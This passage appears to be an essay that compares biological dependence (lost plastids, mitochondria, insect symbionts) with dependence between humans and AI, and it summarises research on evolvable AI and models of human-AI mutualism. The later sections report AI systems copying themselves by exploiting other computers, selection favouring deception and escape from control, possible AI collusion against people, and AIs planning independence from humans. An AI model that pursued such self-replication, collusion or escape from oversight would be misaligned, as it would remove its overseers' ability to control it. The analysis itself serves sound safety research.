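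*Pygsuia* replaced its original pathway for making iron-sulphur clusters, but it still needs the old organelle because the new proteins work inside it. *Entamoeba*, a human gut parasite, probably moved cluster production out of its mitochondrion entirely. The mitochondrion makes no ATP either, but it produces sulphur compounds that the parasite seems to need to form the tough cysts in which it survives outside its host. A relative, *Mastigamoeba*, has one set of NIF enzymes in the organelle and another outside it, which may be an intermediate stage.

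The organelle in *Giardia* may be little more than a leftover. Karnkowska and Hampl point out that the organelle makes iron-sulphur clusters, although it seems to contain no other proteins that use them. *Giardia* may have kept the process there only because it never acquired another way to make the clusters.

An organelle can also lose its genome and survive. Yahalomi, Atkinson and colleagues (2020), in *A cnidarian parasite of salmon*, found that the parasite *Henneguya salminicola* has no mitochondrial genome and has lost genes for respiration with oxygen. *Henneguya* is a microscopic animal, related to jellyfish, that forms cysts in the muscles of salmon. Its cells still contain organelles derived from mitochondria, so it has not escaped dependence. These organelles can no longer make any protein from their own genes.

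### One compound in place of a plastid

Between 5 and 10 per cent of the genes in the malaria parasite's nucleus appear to code for proteins that go to its plastid. Yeh and DeRisi (2011), in *Chemical Rescue of Malaria Parasites Lacking an Apicoplast Defines Organelle Function*, showed that the parasite needs only one product from the plastid while it lives in human blood.

Some antibiotics stop the malaria parasite's plastid from using its genes. Treated parasites complete their 48-hour cycle inside red blood cells and infect new cells as usual. In the next cycle, the plastid fails to copy its DNA or divide, and the parasites die. Yeh and DeRisi gave treated parasites isopentenyl pyrophosphate (IPP), a small molecule from which cells build isoprenoids, a large family of compounds. The parasites survived, and their numbers stayed at 65 per cent or more of those in untreated cultures. Without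 IPP, treated parasites were undetectable by the end of the third cycle.

Several tests suggested that IPP made up for the loss of the plastid rather than protecting it from the antibiotic. Plastid DNA fell at least a hundredfold relative to nuclear DNA. Proteins meant for the plastid kept the targeting signals that the plastid normally removes, and a fluorescent protein that should have collected there was scattered around the cell. The parasites then grew for 26 days with IPP and no antibiotic, but the plastid did not return. When the researchers withdrew the IPP, the parasites died out.

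Most of the proteins that the parasite sends to its plastid therefore do nothing it directly needs at this stage. Many maintain the plastid itself, for example by making iron-sulphur clusters for its enzymes. *Critical role for isoprenoids in apicoplast biogenesis by malaria parasites* reports that IPP also has a role in this upkeep, since the plastid cannot grow or pass to daughter cells if the parasite's supply of IPP stops. An organelle that imports hundreds of proteins can thus look deeply integrated even if the cell needs it for only one product.

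The parasite's need for that product, IPP, is still enough to keep the plastid in place. The experiment needed a high concentration of IPP, and Yeh and DeRisi found no sign of it in a database of 4,229 compounds detected in human serum. A parasite that lost its plastid in a patient's blood would almost certainly die. The parasite also needs the plastid for other things at other stages of its life, including fatty acids when it is in the liver. Yeh and DeRisi suggest that these other stages may explain why it has kept such an elaborate organelle. Alternatively, the parasite may be unable to lose the plastid because it came to rely on it for a few essential functions before it became a parasite.

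Swift, Rajaram and colleagues (2020), in *A mevalonate bypass system facilitates elucidation of plastid biology in malaria parasites*, gave the parasite a substitute pathway by adding bacterial and human genes for four enzymes. These enzymes make IPP from mevalonate, a compound that is cheaper and more stable than IPP. The researchers then destroyed the plastid with an antibiotic. The parasites no longer needed the plastid and grew at nearly the normal rate as long as the researchers supplied enough mevalonate, but they could never again live without it.

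### Plastids lost in nature

The gut parasite *Cryptosporidium* has lost its plastid, and its mitochondrion has shrunk and lost its genome. Janouškovec, Paskerova and colleagues (2019), in *Apicomplexan-like parasites are polyphyletic and widely but selectively dependent on cryptic plastid organelles*, looked for other losses among its relatives. Many of these parasites cannot grow in the laboratory, so the team collected parasite cells from the intestines of marine worms, molluscs and barnacles and sequenced the cells' RNA.

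Plastids in these parasites make up to three things the cell needs: fatty acids, heme, which is part of many proteins, and the building blocks of isoprenoids. The cells seem to have no other way to make these from scratch, so they can lose the plastid only if they take all three from their hosts. Most still need the plastid for at least one. Some have kept it for a single product, which differs among them. In *Lankesteria* the plastid seems to make only fatty acids, while in an unnamed parasite of a marine worm it makes only the building blocks of isoprenoids.

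*Lankesteria* belongs to the eugregarines, a group of parasites of invertebrates. The team found no plastid genes in five other eugregarine lineages. *Lankesteria*, which has plastid genes, sits among them on the family tree, so the group must have lost its plastids at least twice. This raised the number of known plastid losses from two to four, the earlier two being in *Cryptosporidium* and in a group of parasitic dinoflagellates, another kind of single-celled organism. The evidence for the eugregarines is weaker than complete genomes would be, because RNA reveals only the genes that are active in the sampled cells. However, one of the five lineages has a draft genome, and it contains no plastid genes either.

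Janouškovec and colleagues found that free-living members of these groups always keep their plastids, even when they no longer photosynthesize, probably because they cannot get enough of the plastids' products from food. *Kingdom Chromista and its eight phyla* attributes this dependence to the hosts' loss of their own enzymes for making fatty acids and other compounds after they acquired plastids. A lineage could have given up its plastid much more easily before those losses.

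The parasitic dinoflagellate *Hematodinium* supports this argument. According to Karnkowska and Hampl, it could lose its plastid because it had kept versions of the necessary pathways elsewhere in the cell. *Cryptosporidium* replaced what its organelle had supplied by relying on its host's metabolism, and *Monocercomonoides* did so with genes from bacteria.

### Insects that lost or replaced their symbionts

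Very few insects seem to have lost an obligate symbiont without acquiring another. The best candidates are leafhoppers of the subfamily Typhlocybinae. Most leafhoppers drink sap, but these feed on the contents of leaf cells, and Bennett and Moran suggest that the loss of their symbionts was linked to this change of diet. If the new food supplied the amino acids the bacteria had made, the insects would no longer have needed the bacteria for nutrition. They must also have been able to develop without the bacteria, which aphids cannot do even on a richer diet.

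Replacement is more common, though still rare compared with the formation of new insect species. Weevils acquired the bacterium *Nardonella* about 125 million years ago, and several lineages, including grain weevils, have since replaced it. In one group of spittlebugs, the newcomer lives in a different type of cell from its predecessor. Bennett and Moran take this as a sign that the two bacteria lived in the same insects for a time, so the insects were never without a symbiont. Drew and colleagues describe cicadas in which a microbe descended from insect pathogens took over the role of a badly decayed symbiont. The new symbiont is healthier at first, but if it passes only from mother to offspring, it begins to lose genes as its predecessor did, and the insect may eventually have to replace it too.

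### Needing a function and needing a partner

A grain weevil with a new bacterium no longer needs *Nardonella* but still needs a symbiont, so dependence on a particular partner can end while dependence on its function continues. Similarly, some photosynthetic dinoflagellates still rely on a plastid, but not the kind their ancestors had. Kamikawa, Tanifuji and colleagues (2015), in *Plastid Genome-Based Phylogeny Pinpointed the Origin of the Green-Colored Plastid*, compared 52 proteins to trace the unusual green plastid of one of them, *Lepidodinium*. Most photosynthetic dinoflagellates have a plastid that came from a red alga, but this one came from a green alga related to *Pedinomonas*.

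*Monocercomonoides* has gone further in ending its dependence, because it makes iron-sulphur clusters with genes in its own nucleus. The Typhlocybinae may no longer need the function their symbionts performed, or at least may no longer need a symbiont to perform it.

In the cases biologists can reconstruct, the partner's function was available elsewhere or no longer needed by the time the partner disappeared. These cases illustrate the condition about substitute suppliers: the number of functions a partner performs matters less than whether each has a replacement. In human blood, the malaria parasite needs only one compound from its plastid but has no other source of it. *Cryptosporidium* had to replace several compounds and could take them from its host.

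Where the replacement came from affects how independent the host became. A parasite that takes fatty acids from an animal's gut depends on the animal instead of a plastid. *Monocercomonoides* has its own replacement pathway but, like all known oxymonads, lives only in animals, and that way of life may have helped oxymonads lose their mitochondria. All organisms known to have completely lost a mitochondrion or plastid live in or on other organisms.

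### Did any symbiont regain a free life?

The organelle or old symbiont did not go on to live independently in any of these cases. The mitochondria of the oxymonads' ancestors had no genome left by the time they disappeared, so they could not have lived alone. *Nardonella* survives in other weevils but is not known to live outside insects.

Some less dependent symbionts have returned to living without a host. Drew and colleagues report that this has happened in certain lineages of Actinobacteria, a group of bacteria that includes some that live with ants. Beneficial symbionts, they add, seem to have returned to free life more often than they have become parasites. A bacterium can do this if it still has the genes to feed itself and survive outside a host. *Buchnera* would have to regain hundreds of genes. Yeh and DeRisi judged it extremely unlikely that malaria parasites without a plastid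 would regain its function by mutation, which would be a much smaller recovery.

Dependence is therefore easier for a host to end than for its symbiont. Hosts have occasionally become independent of an old partner by acquiring a gene, changing their diet or taking in a new bacterium. A symbiont with a shrunken genome would have to regain many lost abilities at once, because regaining just one would not let it survive outside the host.

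### What is missing from the record

These cases show that ancient dependence can end, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because biologists can study only the lineages that survived. Suppose that of 100 insect lineages that depend on decaying symbionts, 60 die out, 30 survive with the old symbiont and 10 survive with a new one. A quarter of the surviving lineages would have replaced their symbiont, although only a tenth of the original lineages did. Extinction also ends a partnership, but it leaves no living hosts that biologists could study to learn what went wrong.

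Researchers can mistake a reduced organelle for a lost one, or miss a real loss. *Giardia* and several other organisms seemed to lack mitochondria until researchers found the shrunken organelles. Plastids also turned out to be common in parasites where nobody had recognised them. Drew and colleagues warn that reconstructions of ancestral partnerships depend on the quality of the family tree and become less accurate further back in time. A loss can therefore go unnoticed if too few descendants of the lineage are alive, or if nobody has sequenced them.

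Early separations are the hardest to detect. A host that lost its bacterium after a few thousand generations, before either partner had lost an essential gene, might look today exactly like one that never had a symbiont.

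## Whether AI agents and humans meet the conditions for permanent dependence

Some biologists and AI researchers have asked whether people and AI could become bound together the way cells and mitochondria are. The AI they discuss includes agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, and the large models that run them. Their comparisons are mostly about natural selection and control. A more direct test is whether humans and AI meet the conditions that separate permanent partnerships from loose ones. The answer can be different for AI's dependence on humans than for humans' dependence on AI.

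### Humans and AI as one individual

In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole. Their opening paragraphs, reproduced in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describe an AI that does not replicate but is spread through society, where it advises people and learns from them. In the division of labour they imagine, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. The same article lists early signs, such as AI's influence on people's choice of partner and career.

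However, something can influence people without making them dependent on it. A dating app, for example, can change whom somebody marries while leaving them able to find a partner in other ways.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets a stricter test. Humans and AI would form a new individual only if the combination itself reproduced and its offspring inherited its traits. Rainey considers three routes:

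- **AI that persists without reproducing.** Developers retrain and update such systems, which then change the conditions in which people live and have children. Today's large language models broadly fit this description. The combination of human and AI does not reproduce, so this route stops short of a new individual.
- **AI that copies itself and evolves.** Such systems could form partnerships with humans much as bacteria have with their hosts, and the partners' interests could conflict in the same ways.
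- **AI that children inherit.** The AI need not be in anyone's genes. A social rule that gives each child a system derived from those of the parents would be enough. Rainey calls this the clearest candidate.

The third route comes from *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023), which proposed copying algorithms from parents' devices to their children's. In a magazine essay that year, Rainey (2023) predicted that humans and AI would then grow more dependent on each other, until they no longer needed the copying rule to keep them together.

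This route works only if people keep the AI they inherit. If 10 per cent of them switched to an unrelated system each year, only 7 per cent would still have the inherited one after 25 years, or about one human generation (0.9^25). In the model by Lynch and colleagues, selection for helpful symbionts can fail once the chance of acquiring one from another host reaches one half per generation. A switching rate of about 2.7 per cent a year would reach that level. The model describes microbes, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests the rule would have to be strict.

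Rainey also warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts such a transition will control the result. For example, a business might store its routines and decisions in an AI system. Copies of that system could then start new businesses, recruit people to work in them, and keep those who comply.

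Workers in such a business would be less tightly bound to it than mitochondria are to their cells. Each new business would recruit workers from outside, as a bobtail squid collects its bacteria from the sea. Partners that live apart between hosts usually keep the ability to live independently, so the workers could be subordinate at work and still able to leave. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper sets out conditions for a transition and does not predict one.

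### AI bred by people and AI selected in the open

Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in April 2026. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide which systems do well and control their reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. Under such selection, cheating, parasitism and deception reliably appear, even in very simple digital systems.

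They also think breeding is risky. Farmers have selected animals for traits such as milk production that do not affect people's control over them, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may affect that control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control over reproduction favours whatever can escape it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

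The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this is overstated. He and Simon Friederich had argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI would become dangerous in this way if it reproduced without human supervision. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that people still set the tests that decide which systems survive. Chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control than when they were weaker.

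In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this is not yet evolution. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics.

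The chess comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with access to computers can affect the systems meant to contain it. Boudry's argument is stronger for the present, since people still choose which models to train and sell. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

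The distinction matters for dependence, although none of these arguments is directly about it. Breeding can leave a species unable to survive without people. Maize, for instance, can no longer scatter its own seeds because farmers selected plants that held on to them. If people control an AI's copying, being able to survive without them gives it no advantage. In an open environment, selection would favour the copies that needed people least.

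### Corals, algae and an artificial tie

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) considers symbiosis with AI as a safety measure. He suggests that a group of cooperating AIs could restrain selfish ones. But the group might collude against people, so it should not be fully independent of humans.

Hendrycks uses coral to show that very unequal partners can form a symbiosis. Most reef-building corals contain algae that photosynthesize and pass on up to 90 per cent of the organic material they make to the coral, which gives them shelter and the compounds they need. But Hendrycks doubts that humans and AI would stay in a symbiosis. He argues that advanced AI would work more efficiently without people, who would have little to offer in return, so groups made up only of AIs would outcompete mixed groups.

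Hendrycks therefore thinks AI's dependence on people would have to be artificial. Developers could make an AI's propagation depend on people, or design it to work properly only if people are doing well. AIs might eventually evolve ways around either constraint, so Hendrycks recommends these measures only as short-term help.

That is a good argument about ties that exist only in software, since a single change to the code might remove one and the altered copy would lose nothing. But AI also needs electricity and new chips, and an AI that stopped "needing" people in its code would still stop running when the power failed. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on AI being able to meet its physical needs without people, which it cannot yet do. Coral is also a poor model of a permanent tie, since corals can lose their algae when the sea gets too warm, and many then die.

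### What AI agents still need people for

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

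These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Researchers probably keep work that they expect agents to do badly, so the share of all research that agents could do alone is likely lower. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work that researchers handed over.

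Outside tests also find that agents are strongest where a computer can check the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

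AI is nevertheless doing more of the work of improving AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main estimate from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026): capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

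Such figures do not measure AI independence, the fraction of its full output that an AI system could produce without human support. An agent that finishes a task unaided still depends on people to make its chips, maintain the building that houses them and operate the power grid. If everyone stopped work, its output would soon fall to zero, however many research tasks it could do. An AI that copies itself to somebody else's computer has escaped its developer but still relies on the computer's owner to pay for power and repairs, like a parasite that has found a new host.

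AI depends on people for several kinds of support, and it could run much longer without some than without others. Suppose a data centre had a secure power supply but lost 9 per cent of its working chips each year, with nobody to replace them. It would still have half of them after a little over seven years, whereas a power failure could stop it in minutes.

### What people lose when they rely on AI

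The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

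Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. After they had started using it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4 per cent. The difference is 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This is close to the evolved dependence that de Mazancourt and colleagues describe, but nobody's genes changed, so "acquired dependence" would be a better name. The researchers could estimate it only because they had figures from before AI.

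The result is a good reason to suspect skill loss, but it does not prove it, because other explanations are possible. The doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI for the whole period, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The centres were also much busier afterwards, with 1,382 examinations in total compared with 795, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. All 19 doctors were experienced, and newer ones might respond differently. The study did not test whether the doctors' performance would recover after a period without AI.

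*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. Its experiment randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with or without an AI model. Compared with students who practised without AI, those who used an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice but 17 per cent lower in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm. The students who used the ordinary chatbot had failed to learn a skill rather than lost one, but over a generation the result could be the same. The experiment also suggests that the design of an AI system affects how dependent its users become.

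### The conditions applied to both sides

The table applies the seven conditions from the biological cases. The first column repeats the earlier ratings for symbioses. The answers in the other two columns are inferences from the comparison with biology, except where the text below attributes them to a source cited above.

| Condition | AI needing humans | Humans needing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Joint inheritance (helpful) | No | No |
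| Constant presence (necessary) | Yes, so far | For some people and tasks |
| Loss with no route to recovery (necessary) | No | No, though recovery may be slow |
| Compensation by the other partner (helpful) | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer of control over reproduction (uncertain) | Mostly in human hands | No |
| No substitute supplier (necessary) | Yes for physical work, for now | Rarely |
| Many generations (helpful) | Many short ones | No |

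**Joint inheritance.** Developers copy AI models whenever they need to, independently of human reproduction, and children do not inherit their parents' AI. A model can have millions of users and lose any one of them without harm. Figs and their wasps depend on each other without joint inheritance, so it is not essential for dependence, but without it a person and an AI system have no shared descendants to tie their interests together.

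**Constant presence.** No AI system has ever had to survive without people, so developers have never had to select for the abilities it would need. Humans meet this condition only in some settings, because many people still do some or all of their work without AI, and outages force others to. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, but apparently got worse at them anyway. A skill may therefore weaken even when the partner is often absent, though it is unlikely to disappear while people still use it.

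**Loss with no route to recovery.** AI differs most from *Buchnera* on this condition, because *Buchnera* cannot recover the genes it has lost. Developers can store an earlier version of a model and restore it exactly. Anthropic, for example, committed in 2025 to keeping every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. Developers can also train a lost ability back into a model, or teach it using another system's output.

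A more basic difference is that *Buchnera* lost an independence its ancestors had, while AI has no independent ancestors. AI needs people because it has never been able to do certain things, and developers are working to give it more abilities. Its dependence on people is therefore more likely to shrink than to deepen, whereas a symbiont becomes more dependent on its host as it loses genes.

People who lose a skill keep the brain that learned it and can usually relearn the skill from books, recordings or other people, though this could take a long time. If hospitals stopped training doctors to work without AI and the last doctors who could do so retired, a new generation would have to learn with few experienced teachers. That would be a serious problem in an emergency, but it would not be permanent in the way that losing hundreds of genes is.

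**Compensation by the other partner.** People already compensate for agents' weaknesses by checking their work and stepping in when they get stuck. In insects, the host's compensation lets the symbiont's faults accumulate. AI developers, however, have a commercial reason to fix agents' faults. The share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent in seven months, which suggests that developers often succeed.

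Compensation in the other direction, where agents take over work from humans, looks more like the biological cases. Fortune reports that several OpenAI teams stopped holding office hours, where researchers could get help with problems, because agents now handle much of that work. The agents could do the work before the office hours ended, which is the same order of events as in constructive neutral evolution and the Black Queen hypothesis. The teams could easily restart the sessions, at least while they still have people who know the answers.

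Hendrycks describes another way this dependence could grow, even if people lose no skills. AI could help create systems so complicated that only AI can operate them. A programmer as skilled as ever would then still need an agent to maintain code that agents had written. Retraining would not help, because the code would be too complicated for people to maintain.

**Transfer of control over reproduction.** People still decide which models to train, release and retire. In this respect AI resembles a mitochondrion, which cannot divide without proteins from its host. But agents are doing more of the work of building their successors, and if they also decided what to build, people would lose much of this control. Faster research does not show that this has happened, since a research assistant can speed up a project without choosing its aims. No AI system controls human reproduction. Rainey mentions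 a borderline case in which institutions allow people to have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems, but this would require drastic social change.

**No substitute supplier.** AI needs people to do physical work, but it does not need particular people. A model can move to another company or country, just as a grain weevil can do well with a new bacterium. Robots could replace people in general only if they could do every essential job, including building and repairing chips, power stations and other robots.

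Humans have substitutes for nearly everything AI does, because people did most of it themselves a few years ago. They can also choose between models from competing companies. The exceptions would be tasks that people could never do, or systems that have become too complex for them to manage. Even in those cases, one AI could replace another, so people might come to need AI without needing any particular model.

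One condition for permanent dependence is **many generations**. New AI models can replace old ones within months, so AI could go through dozens of generations in 25 years, while humans go through about one. *Pan-Evo* raises the possibility that selection could reduce parts of the human brain whose work AI takes over, but says this could take thousands of generations. Two thousand human generations are about 50,000 years. Any human dependence on AI that forms this century will come from changes in skills, institutions and infrastructure, which people can in principle reverse much faster than genetic changes.

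### Planning a way out

Unlike natural selection, people can plan for a separation. A hospital could schedule regular sessions without AI and test its doctors, and a company could keep staff who understand its systems. Developers could also prepare AI to operate without human workers by building automated factories and power supplies before withdrawing the workers. A sufficiently capable agent might make such plans itself. This foresight makes human dependence on AI, and AI dependence on humans, easier to end than dependence between organisms.

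People may still fail to use an exit that is technically available. If AI finds more adenomas, a hospital that sets aside sessions without it will miss some. A company that keeps staff for work that agents could do has higher costs than its competitors, and may never need those staff. Each can therefore have good reasons to give up its fallback, even if everyone would be safer with one. Hendrycks similarly argues that people choosing which AI systems to keep may be unable in practice to remove agents they depend on, just as it is too late to shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

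## Models of AI dependence on humans

AI systems still rely on people for power, chips and repairs, and some writers hope this dependence will keep the relationship good for both sides. Two papers from November 2026 test that hope with mathematical models. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when people would be better off with AI than they were before it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when natural selection among AI systems would favour those that help people.

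### What dependence is worth to humans

In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share *x* and AI gets the rest. The result depends mainly on four quantities:

- *θ* is AI independence, from 0 for complete dependence on human support to 1 for none.
- *x̄* is the smallest share that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If humans get less, AI loses their support and produces only the fraction *θ* of what it otherwise could.
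- *x*ₕ is the share that gives humans the standard of living they had before AI.
- *κ* is AI capability, the output that AI gets from each unit of resources when it has full human support.

Suppose that the AI gives no weight to human welfare. If it took everything and lost human support, it would produce *κθ*. If it left humans a share large enough to keep their support, it would produce *κ*(1 − *x*). It therefore gains from cooperation only if the human share is less than 1 − *θ*. A share below *x̄* is never worth giving, because the AI would give up resources and lose human support anyway. Humans, meanwhile, are better off than before AI only if they get more than *x*ₕ. A share that suits both sides exists only if

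*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ),

where max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ) is the larger of the two.

For calculations, Mohseni sets human welfare at 1 − exp(−*sx*), where *x* is the human share of resources and *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare, *b*ₕ, was about 0.632. AI's help raises *s*, so humans can reach the same welfare with a smaller share, *x*ₕ = 1/*s*. If *s* = 5, then *x*ₕ = 0.2. If *x̄* = 0.1, the larger of the two shares is 0.2 and the limit is *θ* = 0.8.

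At *θ* = 0.5, giving humans any share between 0.2 and 0.5 leaves both sides better off. At *θ* = 0.9, the AI gains nothing by giving humans more than 0.1, and a share of 0.1 would leave human welfare at 0.39, about 38 per cent lower than before AI. Capability cancels out of the condition, so a more capable AI is no worse a partner if it needs people just as much.

Even below the limit, humans may not get a good share, because the split also depends on each side's bargaining power and on how each would fare if cooperation broke down. If it did, humans might be worse off than before AI existed, for instance because AI had outbid them for land and energy. Mohseni's examples concern lost resources, but lost skills would weaken the human position in the same way. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give humans only enough to keep them working or to match what they would have without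 a deal, whichever was more. In the example, that could leave human welfare at 0.39 even if the AI depended on people completely.

Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A share that would benefit both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining with an AI indifferent to human welfare produced such a share in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

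Competition between AIs for human partners could raise the human share, but not above 1 − *θ*. Competition between people would lower it, because groups that can supply the same thing can undercut each other until they gain nothing from supplying it. Human leverage therefore depends on the lack of a substitute supplier, a condition that also matters greatly in biology.

### How much care could replace dependence

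Once *θ* reaches 1, humans have nothing to offer in exchange. They can then keep their old standard of living only if they can impose heavy costs on the AI or if the AI gives weight to their welfare. Mohseni calls this weight care, or alignment, and means by it only how the AI reliably behaves. If *α* is the weight on human welfare and 1 − *α* the weight on the AI's own output, leaving humans the share *x*ₕ costs *κx*ₕ in output and provides *b*ₕ in welfare. The AI does better by sharing only if *αb*ₕ is greater than (1 − *α*)*κx*ₕ. The care needed is therefore at least

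*κx*ₕ / (*κx*ₕ + *b*ₕ).

With *x*ₕ = 0.2, this is about 0.76 (2/2.632) when *κ* = 10 and about 0.97 (20/20.632) when *κ* = 100. The requirement is at least this high however the two sides bargain. If the AI had all the bargaining power, it would be about 0.84 and 0.98, respectively.

The numbers depend on the units chosen for output and welfare, so 0.97 is not a target engineers could test for. Mohseni's more general claim, that the care needed approaches 1, also assumes that AI goals are insatiable, in the sense that the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI keeps growing relative to its value to humans.

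One objection is that economic growth could make people very cheap to support. If human productivity rose as fast as AI capability, the requirement would stop rising. With *κ* = 100 and *s* = 50, it is 0.76 again. Mohseni accepts this, but replies that people will always need some land, food and energy, and that an AI indifferent to them would have no reason to provide even a little. Another objection is that an independent AI might leave people alone. Mohseni accepts this too, provided that the AI wants nothing that people have. The mutualism would end, but people would not necessarily be worse off than before AI.

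Mohseni assumes that AI independence, *θ*, rises with capability; the model does not show this. Mohseni names two developments that would end dependence: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. If new tasks for people kept appearing, *θ* might never reach 1. In one illustration, *θ* increases steadily from 0.1 to 1 while the AI's bargaining power also grows. If the AI does not care about humans, they fall below their old standard of living when *θ* is about 0.34, although a share that suits both sides exists until *θ* is about 0.67. The order of these two thresholds is informative, but their timing depends entirely on the path that Mohseni chose.

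### Mitochondria, ants and horses

Mitochondria are far weaker than their hosts and have lasted for a billion years or more, which appears to count against this argument. Mohseni replies that a weaker partner lasts for one of two reasons. The first is that the stronger partner still needs it. *Monocercomonoides*, for example, lost its mitochondrion once it could do without one. The second is that the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction and sets the conditions under which it survives. In the second case, humans would be like domestic animals, an outcome that people who hope for a lasting partnership want to avoid.

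There is good biological evidence that a partner's survival depends on whether its host needs it. Some leafhoppers lost their symbionts after a change of diet, and *Transitional genomes and nutritional role reversals identified for dual symbionts of adelgids* mentions several aphid and leafhopper symbionts that have lost the ability to make a particular amino acid in hosts that moved to sap rich in it.

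Control over reproduction is a much weaker protection. The ant *Cardiocondyla obscurior* inherits a bacterium, *Westeberhardia*, whose numbers rise when the ant is short of protein and during its pupal stage. *Metabolic plasticity supports a flexible nutritional symbiosis in Cardiocondyla ants* attributes this mainly to the ant, because the bacterium's gene activity shows no sign of changing between stages. Yet some queens and colonies in nature lack the bacterium, and ants that lose it can adjust their metabolism. The ant's control may even make the loss easier where food contains enough protein.

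Mohseni's own example of horses supports the same conclusion. People controlled the breeding of horses and mules in the United States, and most of the population disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. People could decide how many horses to breed, and they had kept the number high because they needed them. If the same is true of humans and AI, being under AI's control would offer people little security once AI had no use for them.

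The two reasons are hard to separate in the oldest partnerships because both usually apply. Aphids need *Buchnera* and also confine it to special cells. *Weevil endosymbiont dynamics is associated with a clamping of immunity* reports that *Buchnera* numbers rise while the aphid develops and fall as it ages. Most cells likewise need their mitochondria, which cannot divide without the cell.

Dependence can also continue after any benefit has ended. Jeon's amoebae came to need bacteria that left them roughly no better off than before the infection. Mohseni's *θ* measures what AI would lose if human support ended now, so an AI could score low merely because its developers had built it around human workers. Its dependence would give people leverage until someone built an AI that worked without them.

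A partner can be replaced even when the function it performs is still needed. *The secret life of insect-associated microbes and how they shape insect–plant interactions* describes how insects can replace a symbiont that has accidentally lost genes the insects need. Similarly, AI could still need its power stations repaired even if robots replaced the people who repair them.

### Shared failures and human help

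Mohseni mostly treats AI as a single party. Lo and Zhao instead study competing lineages, each made up of many copies of an AI. The copies in a lineage share weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and infrastructure, so a fault in either can disable all of them at once. People may then help to restore them.

In Lo and Zhao's model, a shared failure happens with probability *p* in each AI generation, which lasts one cycle of training and deployment. A self-serving copy puts all its resources into making more copies, while a helpful copy (which Lo and Zhao call "aligned") spends a fraction *c* of them on a service to people. After a failure, people restore a helpful copy with probability *q* and a self-serving one with probability 1 − *q*, so *q* measures how accurately people reward helpfulness.

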